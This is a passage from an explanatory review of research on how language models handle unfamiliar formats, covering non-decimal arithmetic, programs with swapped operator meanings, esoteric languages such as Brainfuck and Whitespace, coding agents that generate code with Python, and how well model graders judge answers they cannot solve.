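On most tasks, models that did better under the default rules also did better under the changed ones. Questions that were harder under the default rules, such as less common chords or sums with more digits, were usually harder under the changed rules too. Wu and colleagues conclude that ordinary test scores remain a good indicator of how a model will do when the rules change.

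That indicator fails when the ordinary test is too easy. Without the step-by-step prompt, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 both scored 100% in base 10, but in base 8 GPT-4 scored 82.3% and GPT-3.5 scored 8.3%. Their identical base-10 scores could not have predicted this tenfold difference.

In the compass task, changing the convention reversed the ranking of GPT-4 and PaLM 2. With the step-by-step prompt, GPT-4 had the highest score under the default convention, at 98%, and PaLM 2 scored 84%. With all directions rotated by 180 degrees, GPT-4 fell to 9%, below the 17% expected from guessing, and PaLM 2 rose to 91%. Both models stated the new directions correctly every time. GPT-4's below-chance score suggests it was consistently applying some other convention rather than guessing. Wu and colleagues mention two possible reasons: the models may have seen different conventions in training, or larger models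 may follow their training text more closely when an instruction contradicts it.

### Other bases in later models

More recent models do better with unfamiliar bases, at least in small problems. In *Investigating the interaction of linguistic and mathematical reasoning in language models* (2025), Bhattacharya, Papadimitriou and colleagues gave models puzzles in which letters stand for the digits of an unknown number system and ordinary numerals give the values. The 30 puzzles covered every base from 4 to 19 except 10, once with the letters A to D and once with random strings in their place. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1-mini solved all 30, GPT-4 solved 28 and GPT-3.5 solved 14.

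These puzzles may not require much understanding of bases. In one example that Bhattacharya and colleagues print from a companion test on the order of digits, AB = 51, AC = 57 and DB = 41, and the task is to find DC. Replacing B with C adds 6, so DC must be 41 + 6 = 47. This method requires no carrying and works in any base where position determines a digit's value. A perfect score on such puzzles shows that the model can spot a regularity, but not that it can add 75 and 48 correctly in base 9.

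In a harder test in October 2026, Liu, Wang and colleagues gave eight open models addition and multiplication problems in bases 7 and 10, with numbers of one to ten digits (*When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?*). The models, from DeepSeek, Alibaba's Qwen series and OpenAI's GPT-OSS series, all write out their reasoning before answering. The base 7 prompt stated the rule for carrying. Each model tried each of 50 problems 32 times for every combination of base, operation and length.

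In base-10 addition, every model solved every problem at least once. In base-7 multiplication, an average of 40% of the problems remained unsolved after 32 attempts. That comparison overstates the effect of the base because the operation changes too. In base-7 addition, the smallest model, with 1.5 billion parameters, solved 8% of the three-digit sums on its first attempt and 98% within 32 attempts. An 8% chance of success on each of 32 independent attempts would give roughly the same result, so the model seems to have had a usable procedure but rarely carried it out without a mistake. A user would still need a way to tell which of the 32 answers was right.

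The limit on output length may explain some of the failures. Liu and colleagues stopped each attempt at 10,240 tokens. Attempts at base-7 multiplication used 7,391 tokens on average, against 2,702 for base-10 addition, so many of the multiplication attempts may have reached the limit. Performance could drop abruptly as the numbers got longer. For DeepSeek's 7-billion-parameter model, the share of base-7 multiplication problems left unsolved rose from 6% at three digits to 74% at four.

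### Swapping the meanings of plus and minus

Changing the base leaves it unclear whether a model fails because the new rule is unfamiliar or because the old one interferes. Computer code allows a cleaner comparison, because a researcher can redefine any symbol. *LLMs Lean on Priors, Not Programming Language Semantics* (Thimmaiah, Zhang and colleagues, 2026; first released in October 2025) took this approach. It gave 11 models short programs in a simplified version of C, along with a complete set of formal rules defining what each symbol does. The models had to give the final value of every variable.

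Suppose a program sets x to 10 and y to 3, then computes x + y. Under the standard rules, the result is 13. One altered version of the language swaps the meanings of + and −, so the result is 7. It also swaps multiplication with division, "less than" with "greater than", "equal" with "not equal", and "and" with "or". Another version keeps the meaning of addition but replaces + with a symbol from the rarely seen Caucasian Albanian alphabet, so the result is still 13. It also replaces words such as "while" and "break".

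A swap makes the stated rule conflict with a learned default. If a model fails to apply the definition at a single step, the default still gives an answer, 13, and nothing in the program signals the mistake. A new symbol has no default meaning, so the model has to use the definition. If interference from the default is the main difficulty, swaps should cause more errors than new symbols.

For most models they did. The table gives the accuracy of six of the models on 162 human-written programs. Thimmaiah and colleagues wrote the rules in two notations. The first figure in each cell is for K, which describes a program's execution in fairly large steps, and the second is for small-step semantics, which breaks it into the smallest possible steps.

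| Model | Standard rules | Swapped meanings | New symbols |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, asked for steps | 78% / 65% | 2% / 3% | 38% / 27% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 93% / 95% | 21% / 3% | 72% / 77% |
| QwQ 32B | 98% / 98% | 71% / 7% | 82% / 86% |
| o3-mini | 100% / 100% | 41% / 63% | 84% / 95% |
| GPT-5-mini | 99% / 100% | 79% / 79% | 94% / 99% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 100% / 99% | 97% / 98% | 94% / 100% |

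These failures do not come from an inability to read the rules. Thimmaiah and colleagues asked the models to choose the English description that matched a formal rule from five options. Most models scored nearly perfectly, with both standard and swapped meanings. The weakest scores, from GPT-4o-mini and a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, were still about 80% to 90%.

Writing out steps did not help with swapped meanings either. With the rules in K, asking GPT-4o-mini for its reasoning raised its accuracy from 26% to 78% on the standard language and from 8% to 38% with new symbols, but accuracy with swapped meanings went from 6% to 2%. The model may have used the ordinary meaning of + at each step, which would give the wrong result even if it worked carefully. Counting how many wrong answers match the ordinary program's result would test this explanation directly.

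The notation of the rules can matter as much as the rules themselves. QwQ 32B, an open model from the Qwen team, was right on 71% of the programs with swapped meanings when the definitions were written in K, but on only 7% when they were written in small-step semantics. On the standard language it scored 98% with both notations. On the swapped programs, o3-mini did better with small-step semantics than with K, so neither notation is easier for every model.

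Gemini 2.5 Pro barely lost accuracy on these programs, whose median length is 19 lines. On automatically generated programs, with a median of 794 lines, it scored 69% under the standard rules. Swapped meanings reduced its score to 26% with the rules in K and 39% with small-step rules, while new symbols reduced it to 49% and 47%, respectively. A model can follow an unfamiliar rule almost perfectly in a short task but fail to follow it in a long one, so tests on short examples may underestimate a format gap.

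A model can score about the same under standard and altered rules and still do badly at both. When models had to list every rule applied and every intermediate state, Gemini 2.5 Pro, using small-step rules, got 32% of the standard programs entirely right and 35% of those with swapped meanings. No other model did better. Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5-mini date from 2025, so these scores may not represent today's strongest models.

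### When new symbols do more damage

New symbols are harder if nobody explains them. Bhattacharya and colleagues rewrote ten linguistics-olympiad puzzles about number words, some with the operations marked and some without. In Drehu, a language of New Caledonia, a phrase for 31 combines the words for one, twenty, one and ten, and the solver has to infer that this means 1 × 20 + 1 + 10. When the puzzles marked these operations with × and +, o1-mini solved nearly all of them. When a made-up word marked each operation, the model had to work out the operators as well as the numbers, and it did worse than with no marking.

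*Predicting Program Exit Code with LLMs and Programming Language Semantics* (Marinov, Thimmaiah and colleagues, September 2026), a follow-up, found that new symbols lowered accuracy more than swapped meanings did, even with full definitions. Models had to say whether a program contained an error and, if so, which rule it broke, but they did not have to run it. The test used 491 valid programs and five faulty versions of each, one for every type of error: dividing by zero, taking a remainder after division by zero, using an undeclared variable, and placing a "break" or a "continue" outside a loop. All the models were open ones from the Qwen, DeepSeek and Ministral families. On the programs written by people, swapped meanings lowered accuracy by a median of 19 points and new symbols by 32.

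Tokenization is unlikely to explain the reversal. The Caucasian Albanian symbols in the earlier study took several tokens each, while Marinov and colleagues chose symbols that take only one. That should have made their new symbols easier to handle.

The choice of errors is a better explanation. The swap leaves "break", "continue" and the remainder symbol unchanged, and an undeclared variable is an error whatever the operators mean. Only division by zero looks different, because with multiplication and division exchanged, 3045 * 0 is the error and 3045 / 0 is harmless. The new symbols also replace "break", "continue" and the remainder symbol. Marinov and colleagues found that swaps reduced accuracy on division by zero, and that new symbols reduced accuracy most on misplaced "break" and "continue" statements.

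The size of the loss is also consistent with this. Division by zero accounts for one program in six, so a model that missed all of these and nothing else would lose 16.7 points. Swapped meanings lowered the three strongest models' scores by 18 to 27 points on human-written programs. The two studies are therefore compatible. Swapping operators' meanings lowers scores a lot when the answer depends on those operators at many steps, as it does in running a program, and much less when most of the errors to be found don't involve them.

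Some of the lost accuracy reflects strict scoring, which required a model to cite the exact number of the broken rule. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B once correctly identified a remainder by zero but cited Rule 24 instead of Rule 23. Qwen2.5-Coder 32B recognised that a five-line program with a misplaced "continue" was invalid but cited the rule for "break". More often, the strongest models erred on these short programs by accepting a faulty program as valid.

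## Programs in unfamiliar languages, with and without tools

Esoteric programming languages, which people invent as puzzles or jokes, differ from mainstream languages in almost every respect, far more than a version of C with a few operators swapped. *EsoLang-Bench* (Sharma and Chopra, 2026) tests models on writing short programs in five of them. A Befunge-98 program is a grid of characters that the computer can read in any of four directions. Whitespace uses only spaces, tabs and line breaks. Unlambda has functions but no variables, a Shakespeare program reads like the script of a play, and Brainfuck has eight symbols.

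The benchmark has 80 problems, 20 at each of four difficulty levels, from repeating a line of text to finding the longest increasing subsequence in a list. A program counts as correct only if its output is exactly right on all six test inputs. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro solved every problem in Python and JavaScript. Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 and Alibaba's Qwen3-235B each failed one problem in each language.

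In the esoteric languages, no model scored above 11.2% (nine of 80 problems) or solved anything above the easiest level. Sharma and Chopra tried five ways of prompting, all with documentation for the language. GPT-5.4 scored 11.2% in Befunge-98 when it could revise each program up to five times after seeing what the program did, and 2.5% with only the documentation.

These scores may come from older models than the ones the paper now names. The revised version lists GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Kimi K2.5, but an earlier version gives exactly the same figures for GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Kimi K2. Newer models would be very unlikely to match every old score.

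### The same program in Python and Brainfuck

In Python, `print(input())` reads a line of text and prints it. A Brainfuck program that does the same is `,[.,]`.

Brainfuck works on a row of cells, each holding a number from 0 to 255 and starting at 0. A pointer marks the current cell. The symbols `>` and `<` move the pointer right and left, and `+` and `-` raise and lower the current cell by one. A comma reads one character of input and stores its numeric code in the current cell, and a full stop prints the character whose code is there. The symbol `[` jumps past the matching `]` if the current cell holds 0, and `]` jumps back to the matching `[` if it holds anything else. So the program `,[.,]` reads and prints one character at a time until the input runs out, when the comma stores 0 and the loop ends.

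Adding two numbers is much harder. Python needs two short lines:

`a, b = map(int, input().split())`
`print(a + b)`

A first attempt at adding two numbers in Brainfuck might be `,>,[<+>-]<.`, which reads two characters into neighbouring cells, adds the second value to the first one unit at a time, and prints the result. Given the input "5 7", it reads the 5 and the space, whose codes are 53 and 32, and prints character 85, the letter U. A correct program has to skip the space, convert characters to digits, handle minus signs, carry between cells and convert the result back to characters. In a later experiment, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 submitted a correct program 24,500 characters long.

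### Is unfamiliarity the cause?

Sharma and Chopra attribute the failures mainly to a lack of training text. They point out that all five languages are Turing-complete, so any problem that can be solved in Python can also be solved in each of them. The solution may still take more work, however. A compiler could mechanically translate a Python solution into Brainfuck, but the translation would involve far more than swapping one set of digits for another. The 89-point difference between 100% and 11.2% therefore reflects both a format gap and a real increase in difficulty.

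They reply to this objection that difficulty alone does not reduce the best models to single-digit scores. They cite AI systems that won medals at the International Mathematical Olympiad and solved open mathematical problems, and models that do well in Rust, a language with less public code than Python. The mathematical results show that models can solve hard problems, but not how hard it is to write Brainfuck. A programmer with years of practice in both Python and Brainfuck would still add two numbers faster in Python. Rust is a closer comparison, but it has variables, functions and built-in arithmetic, so it is not nearly as awkward as Brainfuck.

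Sharma and Chopra concede that establishing the cause would take a controlled experiment, such as training models on different amounts of an invented language. Elsewhere, they say the languages' deliberately exotic syntax is a more important source of difficulty than the lack of training text.

Among the five languages, the amount of public code is a poor guide to the scores. The table lists the number of GitHub projects tagged with each language and the best score any model achieved in it under any prompting strategy. Python has 684,596 tagged projects.

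| Language | Tagged projects | Best score |
|---|---|---|
| Brainfuck | 2,028 | 6.2% |
| Whitespace | 125 | 0% |
| Befunge-98 | 86 | 11.2% |
| Unlambda | 25 | 1.2% |
| Shakespeare | 11 | 2.5% |

The error types do not clearly support the explanation either. Sharma and Chopra argue that models fail to write valid code in the rarest languages but write valid code that does the wrong thing in the less rare ones. However, according to the *EsoLang-Bench* website, 59% of the errors in Shakespeare, the rarest language, occurred while the program was running, so the interpreter (the software that runs the code) had accepted it as valid.

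The score of zero in Whitespace is probably weak evidence about models' programming ability. One prompting strategy added three solved examples, and the examples the paper lists are problems from the test itself. A model that copied those solutions would have scored 3.8% if the problems counted as usual. No model scored even that much in Whitespace, which suggests trouble with producing the characters. Sharma and Chopra checked that tokenizers can represent a correct Whitespace program, but that doesn't mean a model will output the characters reliably. They found that models added visible text, such as an introduction in English, and that the interpreter rejected it. They also say, however, that Whitespace ignores visible characters. The spaces between English words would still count as code and could spoil the program.

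Worked examples hardly changed the scores in the other languages. They helped GPT-4 much more in base 9, perhaps because it already knew how to add. *In-Context Learning for Esoteric Programming Languages* (2025) tested four more languages, including Pyth, a very terse relative of Python. Sharma and Chopra report that examples raised accuracy in Pyth from 16.7% to 30.8%, and suggest that models could draw on their knowledge of Python, which Brainfuck does not resemble.

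### Could the token limit have cut answers short?

Sharma and Chopra limited each response to 32,000 tokens and do not report how many responses reached the limit. If each symbol took one token, a 24,500-character program would leave 7,500 tokens for any reasoning that counted towards the limit. Opus 4.6's later program for adding the numbers from 1 to N had 32,522 characters and would not have fitted. Tokenizers often combine repeated symbols, though, and both programs came from software that writes much longer code than a person would. The same software's program for telling even numbers from odd ones had only 2,134 characters, which would fit easily.

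Truncated programs can account for only a minority of the Brainfuck failures. A program that stops inside a loop has an unmatched bracket, which the interpreter rejects before running anything, and such rejections made up 12% to 20% of results. But a model can also reach its output limit while still reasoning and return nothing, as one developer reported of Gemini 2.5 Pro. An empty Brainfuck program is valid and prints nothing, so it would look like a logic error, the website's category for 84% of Brainfuck errors. An empty Befunge-98 program would loop until the interpreter stopped it, which would look like a runtime error, the category for 93% of Befunge-98 errors. Many other mistakes would produce the same pattern, so only the models' raw output could show how often the limit caused failures.

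### Agents that generate the code with Python

In *Frontier Coding Agents Use Metaprogramming to Adapt to Unfamiliar Programming Languages*, Sharma, Thorat and Chopra (June 2026) tested models as coding agents, which can edit files and run programs. They used the same 80 problems in four of the languages, leaving out Unlambda because its interpreter was slow. Each agent worked through all the problems for one language in a single session and kept its files from one problem to the next. It could run its own tests any number of times, and had three attempts to pass six hidden tests.

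The table compares the results with scores on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real bugs in Python projects.

| Agent | SWE-bench Verified | Whitespace | Shakespeare | Befunge-98 | Brainfuck | Average of the four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 78.2% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 98.8% | 99.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 79.6% | 100% | 87.5% | 80.0% | 80.0% | 86.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 79.2% | 100% | 70.0% | 80.0% | 15.0% | 66.3% |
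| GPT-5.4 mini | 73.0% | 88.8% | 21.3% | 13.8% | 6.3% | 32.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 73.3% | 81.3% | 7.5% | 5.0% | 5.0% | 24.7% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 76.8% | 31.3% | 2.5% | 6.3% | 5.0% | 11.3% |

Sharma and colleagues ran every combination of agent and language three times, and the number of solved problems never varied by more than two, so these differences are reliable. GPT-5.4 and Kimi K2.5 are less than two points apart on SWE-bench Verified and almost level (84.1% and 83.9%) on LiveCodeBench, a set of competitive programming problems, but they are 88 points apart here. The familiar benchmarks did separate some of the agents. For example, Haiku 4.5 scored only 41.2% on LiveCodeBench, about half the score of any other agent.

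The strongest agents often avoided writing Brainfuck themselves. Opus 4.6 wrote its first three programs by hand, but its handwritten program for adding two integers failed. It then wrote a set of Python functions that output Brainfuck. One function calculates the pointer's distance from a given cell and outputs that many `>` or `<` symbols. Others generate code to copy values, test conditions, or do arithmetic on numbers stored one decimal digit per cell. Opus combined these functions into a Python program, which generated the 24,500 characters of Brainfuck that passed. Opus reused the functions in later problems. When generated code failed, the successful agents corrected the Python and reran it rather than editing the Brainfuck.

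Sharma and colleagues call this metaprogramming. The model works in a familiar format and leaves the conversion to a program, which tracks the pointer reliably. Because the model writes only the Python, it also largely avoids the token limit, which was 32,000 per turn for the agents too. In Whitespace, Opus wrote a converter before attempting the first problem, so it never had to type the invisible characters itself.

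### Forbidding generators and sharing them

When Sharma and colleagues forbade agents to generate code this way, Opus 4.6 solved 27 Brainfuck problems, down from 64, and GPT-5.4 solved 29, down from 79. Scores in Befunge-98 also fell sharply. Generators written in languages other than Python also worked. GPT-5.4 solved 77 Brainfuck problems with JavaScript and 79 with Rust, while Opus 4.6 solved 63 and 55.

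To enforce the ban on generators, Sharma and colleagues took away the agents' access to the shell, the command line on which they normally ran their tests. They report keeping everything else the same. If the agents had no other way to run a program, part of the fall comes from losing the ability to test. Writing the code directly also meant that every symbol counted toward the token limit again.

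A second experiment gives firmer evidence that the generators themselves matter. Three weaker agents received written advice based on the strongest agents' methods, either alone or with a library of Python functions for generating code. The library contained no solutions to the test problems. The table shows how many of the 80 problems each agent solved.

| Agent and language | No help | Advice | Advice and library |
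|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.6, Brainfuck | 12 | 12 | 64 |
| GPT-5.4 mini, Brainfuck | 5 | 8 | 53 |
| Haiku 4.5, Brainfuck | 4 | 3 | 7 |
| Sonnet 4.6, Befunge-98 | 64 | 66 | 78 |
| GPT-5.4 mini, Befunge-98 | 11 | 15 | 64 |
| Haiku 4.5, Befunge-98 | 4 | 5 | 4 |

Sharma and colleagues conclude that Sonnet and GPT-5.4 mini had the idea of building the functions but lacked the ability to do it. That fits the results, although the library also supplied a good deal of the solution. Its Brainfuck functions handle decimal arithmetic and printing, which account for much of the difficulty of adding two numbers in the language. Haiku could not make use of even this much help.

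Being able to run code was not enough for a model to do well. Haiku stayed near the bottom whether it could run three tests per problem or an unlimited number, while Opus improved steadily as the limit rose. In the earlier version of *EsoLang-Bench*, two coding agents with access to an interpreter were also tested on Brainfuck problems. OpenAI's Codex solved 13.8% of them, and Anthropic's Claude Code, running Opus 4.5, solved 12.5%. Opus 4.6 solved 80% a few months later, but the test procedure had changed along with the model, so it is unclear how much each contributed.

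### Reviewing code by running it or by reading it

A model reviewing someone else's program can also work with or without tools. If it can run `,>,[<+>-]<.` on the input "5 7", it will get the letter U and can reject the program without understanding the code. Without an interpreter, it has to trace the pointer and account for input arriving as character codes. A developer who validates a reviewer with an interpreter and then deploys it without one hasn't tested its ability to review programs by reading them.

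Tools may help reviewers more than they help writers, because a reviewer does not have to produce any code in the unfamiliar language. But running a program tests only the inputs the reviewer tries. A Brainfuck adder that keeps each number in one cell could pass on 5 + 7 and fail on 999 + 1, since a cell cannot hold more than 255. A reviewer who knows how the language stores numbers is more likely to try a large one.

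The agent study measured only how well models write code. *EsoLang-Bench* comes closest to measuring review with a strategy in which one model wrote the program and a second acted as critic. The critic read the failed program and the interpreter's output, then gave advice in plain English. Sharma and Chopra found no statistically significant difference between this and giving the writer the interpreter's output directly. Their table suggests that the critic did slight harm, since it never led to a higher score in the 25 combinations of model and language and led to a lower one in 12. These scores do not show how often the critic's diagnosis was right, because the writer may have been unable to follow good advice.

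Developers often ask models to make a program faster without changing what it does, and someone then has to check that the two versions are equivalent. *Assessing LLM Program Reasoning through Equivalence Proofs* (Wang, Miltner and Chen, November 2026) tested five models on this kind of review: GPT-6.1-Sol and GPT-6-Luna from OpenAI, Claude Opus 5.5, Qwen3.8-27B, and GLM-5.3. Wang and colleagues wrote 100 pairs of equivalent programs in each of two invented notations. One uses unfamiliar symbols for ordinary operations. The other also inverts the conditions, so that a loop runs while its stated condition is false.

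When the models could explain their verdicts however they liked, each was right on at least 66% of the tasks. The two programs in every pair are equivalent, so this score measures how often a reviewer approves a sound rewrite. It doesn't measure how often a reviewer catches a faulty one, since a reviewer that approved everything would score 100%. It also doesn't measure the gap between familiar and unfamiliar formats, because both notations are unfamiliar.

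A correct verdict can also rest on a faulty argument. Wang and colleagues give the example of two versions of a program that draws a fractal pixel by pixel. The original resets the variables x and y after finishing a pixel, while the faster version resets them just before starting the next. Opus 5.5 correctly judged the versions equivalent, but it argued in part that x and y always have the same values in both versions at the top of the main loop. In one run, x and y are both 0 at that point in the original, while x is still 5 in the faster version.

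To expose such errors, Wang and colleagues asked the models for proofs that software could check. A proof divides the programs into matching fragments. For each pair of fragments, it includes a claim about how the two programs' variables are related before and after the fragments run. The software uses an automated solver called cvc5 to check each claim, then checks that the claims fit together. Depending on the model, 36% to 94% of tasks had an accepted proof.

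A model that can follow a program can't necessarily prove something about it. Qwen3.8-27B correctly predicted the output of both programs in more than 90% of pairs, yet it produced the fewest accepted proofs. Predicting an output means working through one set of inputs, while a proof has to cover all of them.

Wang and colleagues also compared the models' judgements of individual claims with the solver's. The models accepted 27 of the 411 claims the solver had refuted, a miss rate of 6.6%. These claims were single steps in proofs, so a reviewer's miss rate for faults in whole programs might be higher or lower.

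Feedback from the checking software raised the overall share of accepted proofs from 56.4% to 80%, and the two strongest models exceeded 97%. GPT-6-Luna's share rose from 40.5% to 73.5%. But models could leave steps unproved for the solver to confirm, and some did so much more than others. On the 146 tasks where both OpenAI models ended with an accepted proof, the unproved steps covered 7% of the program statements for GPT-6.1-Sol and 77% for GPT-6-Luna, which therefore depended on the solver to support most of its argument.

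## Whether a grader shares the solver's gaps

A model can solve a task correctly but grade it wrongly, or the reverse. For example, a model that writes Brainfuck well may still approve a faulty program, while a reviewer that runs the program can find a fault in code it could not have written. The table shows the four possible cases for 75 + 48 in base 9, where the right answer is 134 and a model that ignores the base answers 123.

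| Can it solve the problem? | Can it grade answers? | What the model does with 75 + 48 in base 9 |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Answers 134, accepts 134 and rejects 123 |
| Yes | No | Answers 134, but accepts 123 at the end of a fluent solution |
| No | Yes | Answers 123, but rejects 123 after checking the right-hand column of someone else's working |
| No | No | Answers 123, accepts 123 and rejects 134 |

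A developer can't learn how well a model grades in an unfamiliar format just by giving it problems to solve, because the two abilities don't always go together. A model may misjudge answers to a problem it can solve, or correctly judge answers to one it can't. *S2J* calls the first kind of mismatch the "solve-to-judge gap" and defines it as P(j = 0 | s = 1), the probability that a model judges answers wrongly (j = 0) given that it solves the problem correctly (s = 1). *RealMath-Eval* (2026), which compares model graders with experts on students' mathematics, describes a related failure in two of its printed cases, where the grader named the student's key error but still gave too high a mark.

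The opposite mismatch, grading without being able to solve, requires a way to check an answer that avoids the hard step.

### Checking an answer without solving the problem

Chen, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Competence, Not Accuracy*, model a grader that has no such way. It works out its own answer, accepts a candidate answer that matches and rejects any other. Suppose its own answer is right with probability c. It then accepts right answers with probability c, and it accepts a wrong answer only when it has made the same mistake, which happens with probability ρ. The probability that it scores a random right answer above a random wrong one, counting ties as half, is

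½ × (1 + c − ρ)

A grader that guesses scores 50%. If a question has k possible answers and the grader's mistakes are spread evenly across the wrong ones, ρ is (1 − c) / (k − 1). On four-option questions, a grader that solves 70% would score 80%, and one that solves 25% would score 50%. With free-text answers, two unrelated mistakes rarely match, so ρ is close to zero and the grader that solves 70% would score about 85%.

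Base 9 is hard to fit into this model because the answers are free text, but one mistake is much more likely than the others. If a grader gets the correct answer, 134, in 25% of attempts and the common wrong answer, 123, in 65%, the formula gives 30%, which is well below chance.

Chen and colleagues compared judges' scores with known right answers. The scores were no better than chance on research mathematics, where the judges could barely solve the problems, but they were usable on factual questions and graduate-level science. The model covers only questions with a single right answer, graded without criteria or evidence. Outside those limits, Chen and colleagues expect grading to be easier than solving, for example when checking the units of an answer, a boundary condition, or one step of someone else's proof.

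A grader can also use documents in place of the ability to solve the problem itself. In *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026) describe a user who asked an assistant what it costs to add a second floor to a house. The assistant retrieved three passages and replied that they did not settle the question. A judge given only this reply found nothing wrong with it in three attempts. When the same judge also received the passages, it pointed out that one of them gave a price range.

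Kumar and colleagues also tested a small model that cannot answer questions and only checks whether a statement follows from a text. Given the source documents, it found 92.7% of the errors in text based on them, versus 91.5% for a language model, and raised a quarter fewer false alarms. On summaries, which reword the source, it did little better than chance.

A correct reference answer makes grading easier still, because the grader only has to compare two answers. In *KCSAT-ML* (2026), a benchmark of exam questions, GPT-5 received the correct answer along with each response. Its verdict matched a rule-based program's on 99.31% of 70,431 responses. But the program could extract a final answer from only 74% of the responses to those questions, so the agreement figure is weak evidence about oddly formatted answers.

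Some graders overrule a reference that contradicts what they learned in training. In *Judging Against the Reference*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) replaced correct references with wrong ones and asked 13 judges to grade against the new ones. On a set of science questions, swapping in a random answer of the same type cut GPT-4o's accuracy from 98.5% to 49.8%. The judges usually erred by rejecting an answer that matched the new reference. Accuracy hardly changed when the new reference was an answer the judge itself believed, so the judges were able to grade against a replaced reference.

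A grader with this habit might reject 134 even if the prompt gave 134 as the reference. Lee and colleagues found that larger models were no more faithful to the reference than smaller ones in the same family, and that asking for reasoning or adding examples did not solve the problem. But models trained to reason did much better. GPT-5 lost at most 2.8 points in their main comparison. On the science questions, Qwen3 30B lost 49.3 points, while the version that reasons before answering lost 13.8.

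References can also mislead a judge when many answers are acceptable. When a judge evaluated news summaries, giving it the source article raised its precision, the share of the errors it flagged that were real. Kumar and colleagues found that adding a correct reference summary removed 82% of that gain, perhaps because the judge treated harmless differences from the reference as errors.

### A base-9 grading test from 2023

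Zeng, Yu and colleagues (2023) ran the most direct test of a format gap in grading, in *Evaluating Large Language Models at Evaluating Instruction Following*. They gave models a two-digit sum in base 9 with two worked solutions and asked which was better. One solution was correct, and the other used base-10 addition but was presented as base 9. As a control, they set the same sums in base 10, which made the base-10 answer correct and the base-9 answer wrong. They showed each pair of solutions in both orders.

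For 75 + 48 in base 9, the two solutions differ at the first step. The correct one has 5 + 8 = 14, with 4 written and 1 carried, while the other has 5 + 8 = 13, with 3 written and 1 carried. A grader that knows when to carry in base 9 can stop reading there, which is why Zeng and colleagues assumed that grading would be easier than solving.

The table shows how often two of the models chose the correct solution.

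| What the grader did | GPT-4, base 9 | GPT-4, base 10 | PaLM 2, base 9 | PaLM 2, base 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chose without explaining | 21.3% | 63.9% | 55.6% | 46.3% |
| Reasoned, then chose | 22.2% | 84.3% | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| Reasoned about both orders, then reconciled any conflict | 22.2% | 87.0% | 42.6% | 43.5% |
| First wrote its own criteria and reference answer | 93.5% | 94.4% | 52.8% | 92.6% |

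Every prompt also contained general rules, such as giving priority to whether a solution honestly carries out the instruction.

A grader that guesses would score 50%, and so would one that always picks the solution in the same position. One version of ChatGPT did the latter in both bases when it chose without explaining. GPT-4's 21.3% has a different cause. It picked the same solution in both orders for 72.2% of the sums. These two figures imply that it consistently picked the wrong solution for about 65% of the sums and the right one for about 7%. Reversing all its verdicts would have made it right 78.7% of the time, so it could tell the solutions apart but usually picked the one with the familiar answer. Under Chen and colleagues' formula, a score of 21.3% means that ρ exceeds c by 57 points, so a grader that worked this way would have reached the base-10 answer far more often than the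 right one.

When GPT-4 reasoned before choosing, it picked the base-10 solution for 78% of sums in base 9 and 84.3% of sums in base 10, so the base stated in the question hardly affected its choice. Its accuracy in base 10 could therefore come largely from a preference for base-10 solutions rather than from competent grading.

GPT-4's gap almost disappeared when it wrote criteria and a reference answer before grading, but it is unclear why. Zeng and colleagues tested the two steps only together on these sums. On their main benchmark of 419 pairs of outputs, neither step helped GPT-4 much. Its average accuracy was 83.7% with the rules alone and 85.4% with both steps added. Many of its reference answers for the base-9 sums may also have been wrong, because the test used only sums that GPT-4 had failed to solve without worked examples. A wrong reference could still have helped if, for example,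 it carried at nine and erred only in the left-hand column, because it would then agree with the correct solution on the step that matters. Counting the correct references would show whether GPT-4 needed a right answer or only had to attempt the sum before reading a tempting mistake.

The repair did not work for the other models. It raised PaLM 2's accuracy to 92.6% in base 10 but left it near chance in base 9, a format gap of 40 points. A developer who tested the repair only in base 10 would have had good reason to trust it.

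Zeng and colleagues kept only base-9 sums that GPT-4 had answered wrongly with zero, one, two and four worked examples and correctly with 16, so these figures do not estimate how it graded base-9 sums in general. They reasoned that a model would easily recognise an answer it could already produce, which would make the test trivial. The selection makes this a good test of grading without reliable solving ability, but it probably lowers the score. The wrong solution also always contained the most tempting mistake. The set is small too. Zeng and colleagues do not state its size, but the percentages fit 54 sums, each shown in both orders.

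No one appears to have published a repeat of the test with a newer model. In the closest recent evidence, GPT-5's performance fell only slightly when Lee and colleagues swapped the references, which suggests that today's reasoning models would do much better on the test. This evidence is indirect, though, because following a reference requires no arithmetic.

### Grading questions that the grader got wrong

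*No Free Labels* (Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues, 2025) tested self-written references on more varied questions. Finance professionals wrote 160 questions with reference answers, and another 40 questions, on mathematics and reasoning, came from an existing benchmark. Six models answered all 200, and experts marked the answers. Five of the six then acted as judges, picking the correct answer from pairs in which one was right and one was wrong.

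The table gives each judge's agreement with the experts as Cohen's κ, which is 1 for complete agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. The table separates questions the judge had itself answered correctly from those it had answered wrongly.

| Judge | Right: no reference | Right: own reference | Right: human reference | Wrong: no reference | Wrong: own reference | Wrong: human reference |
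|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.78 | 0.86 | 0.92 | 0.30 | 0.16 | 0.83 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.79 | 0.86 | 0.93 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.92 |
| Phi 4 | 0.67 | 0.88 | 0.91 | −0.08 | −0.08 | 0.75 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.65 | 0.69 | 0.78 | 0.21 | 0.14 | 0.63 |
| Yi 1.5 34B | 0.31 | 0.53 | 0.77 | 0.13 | 0.02 | 0.56 |

Without a reference answer, every judge agreed with the experts less on questions it could not answer than on questions it could. A human reference answer restored most of the agreement on those questions, so the judges mainly lacked the right answer. Part of the drop could still be because harder questions have answers that are harder to tell apart.

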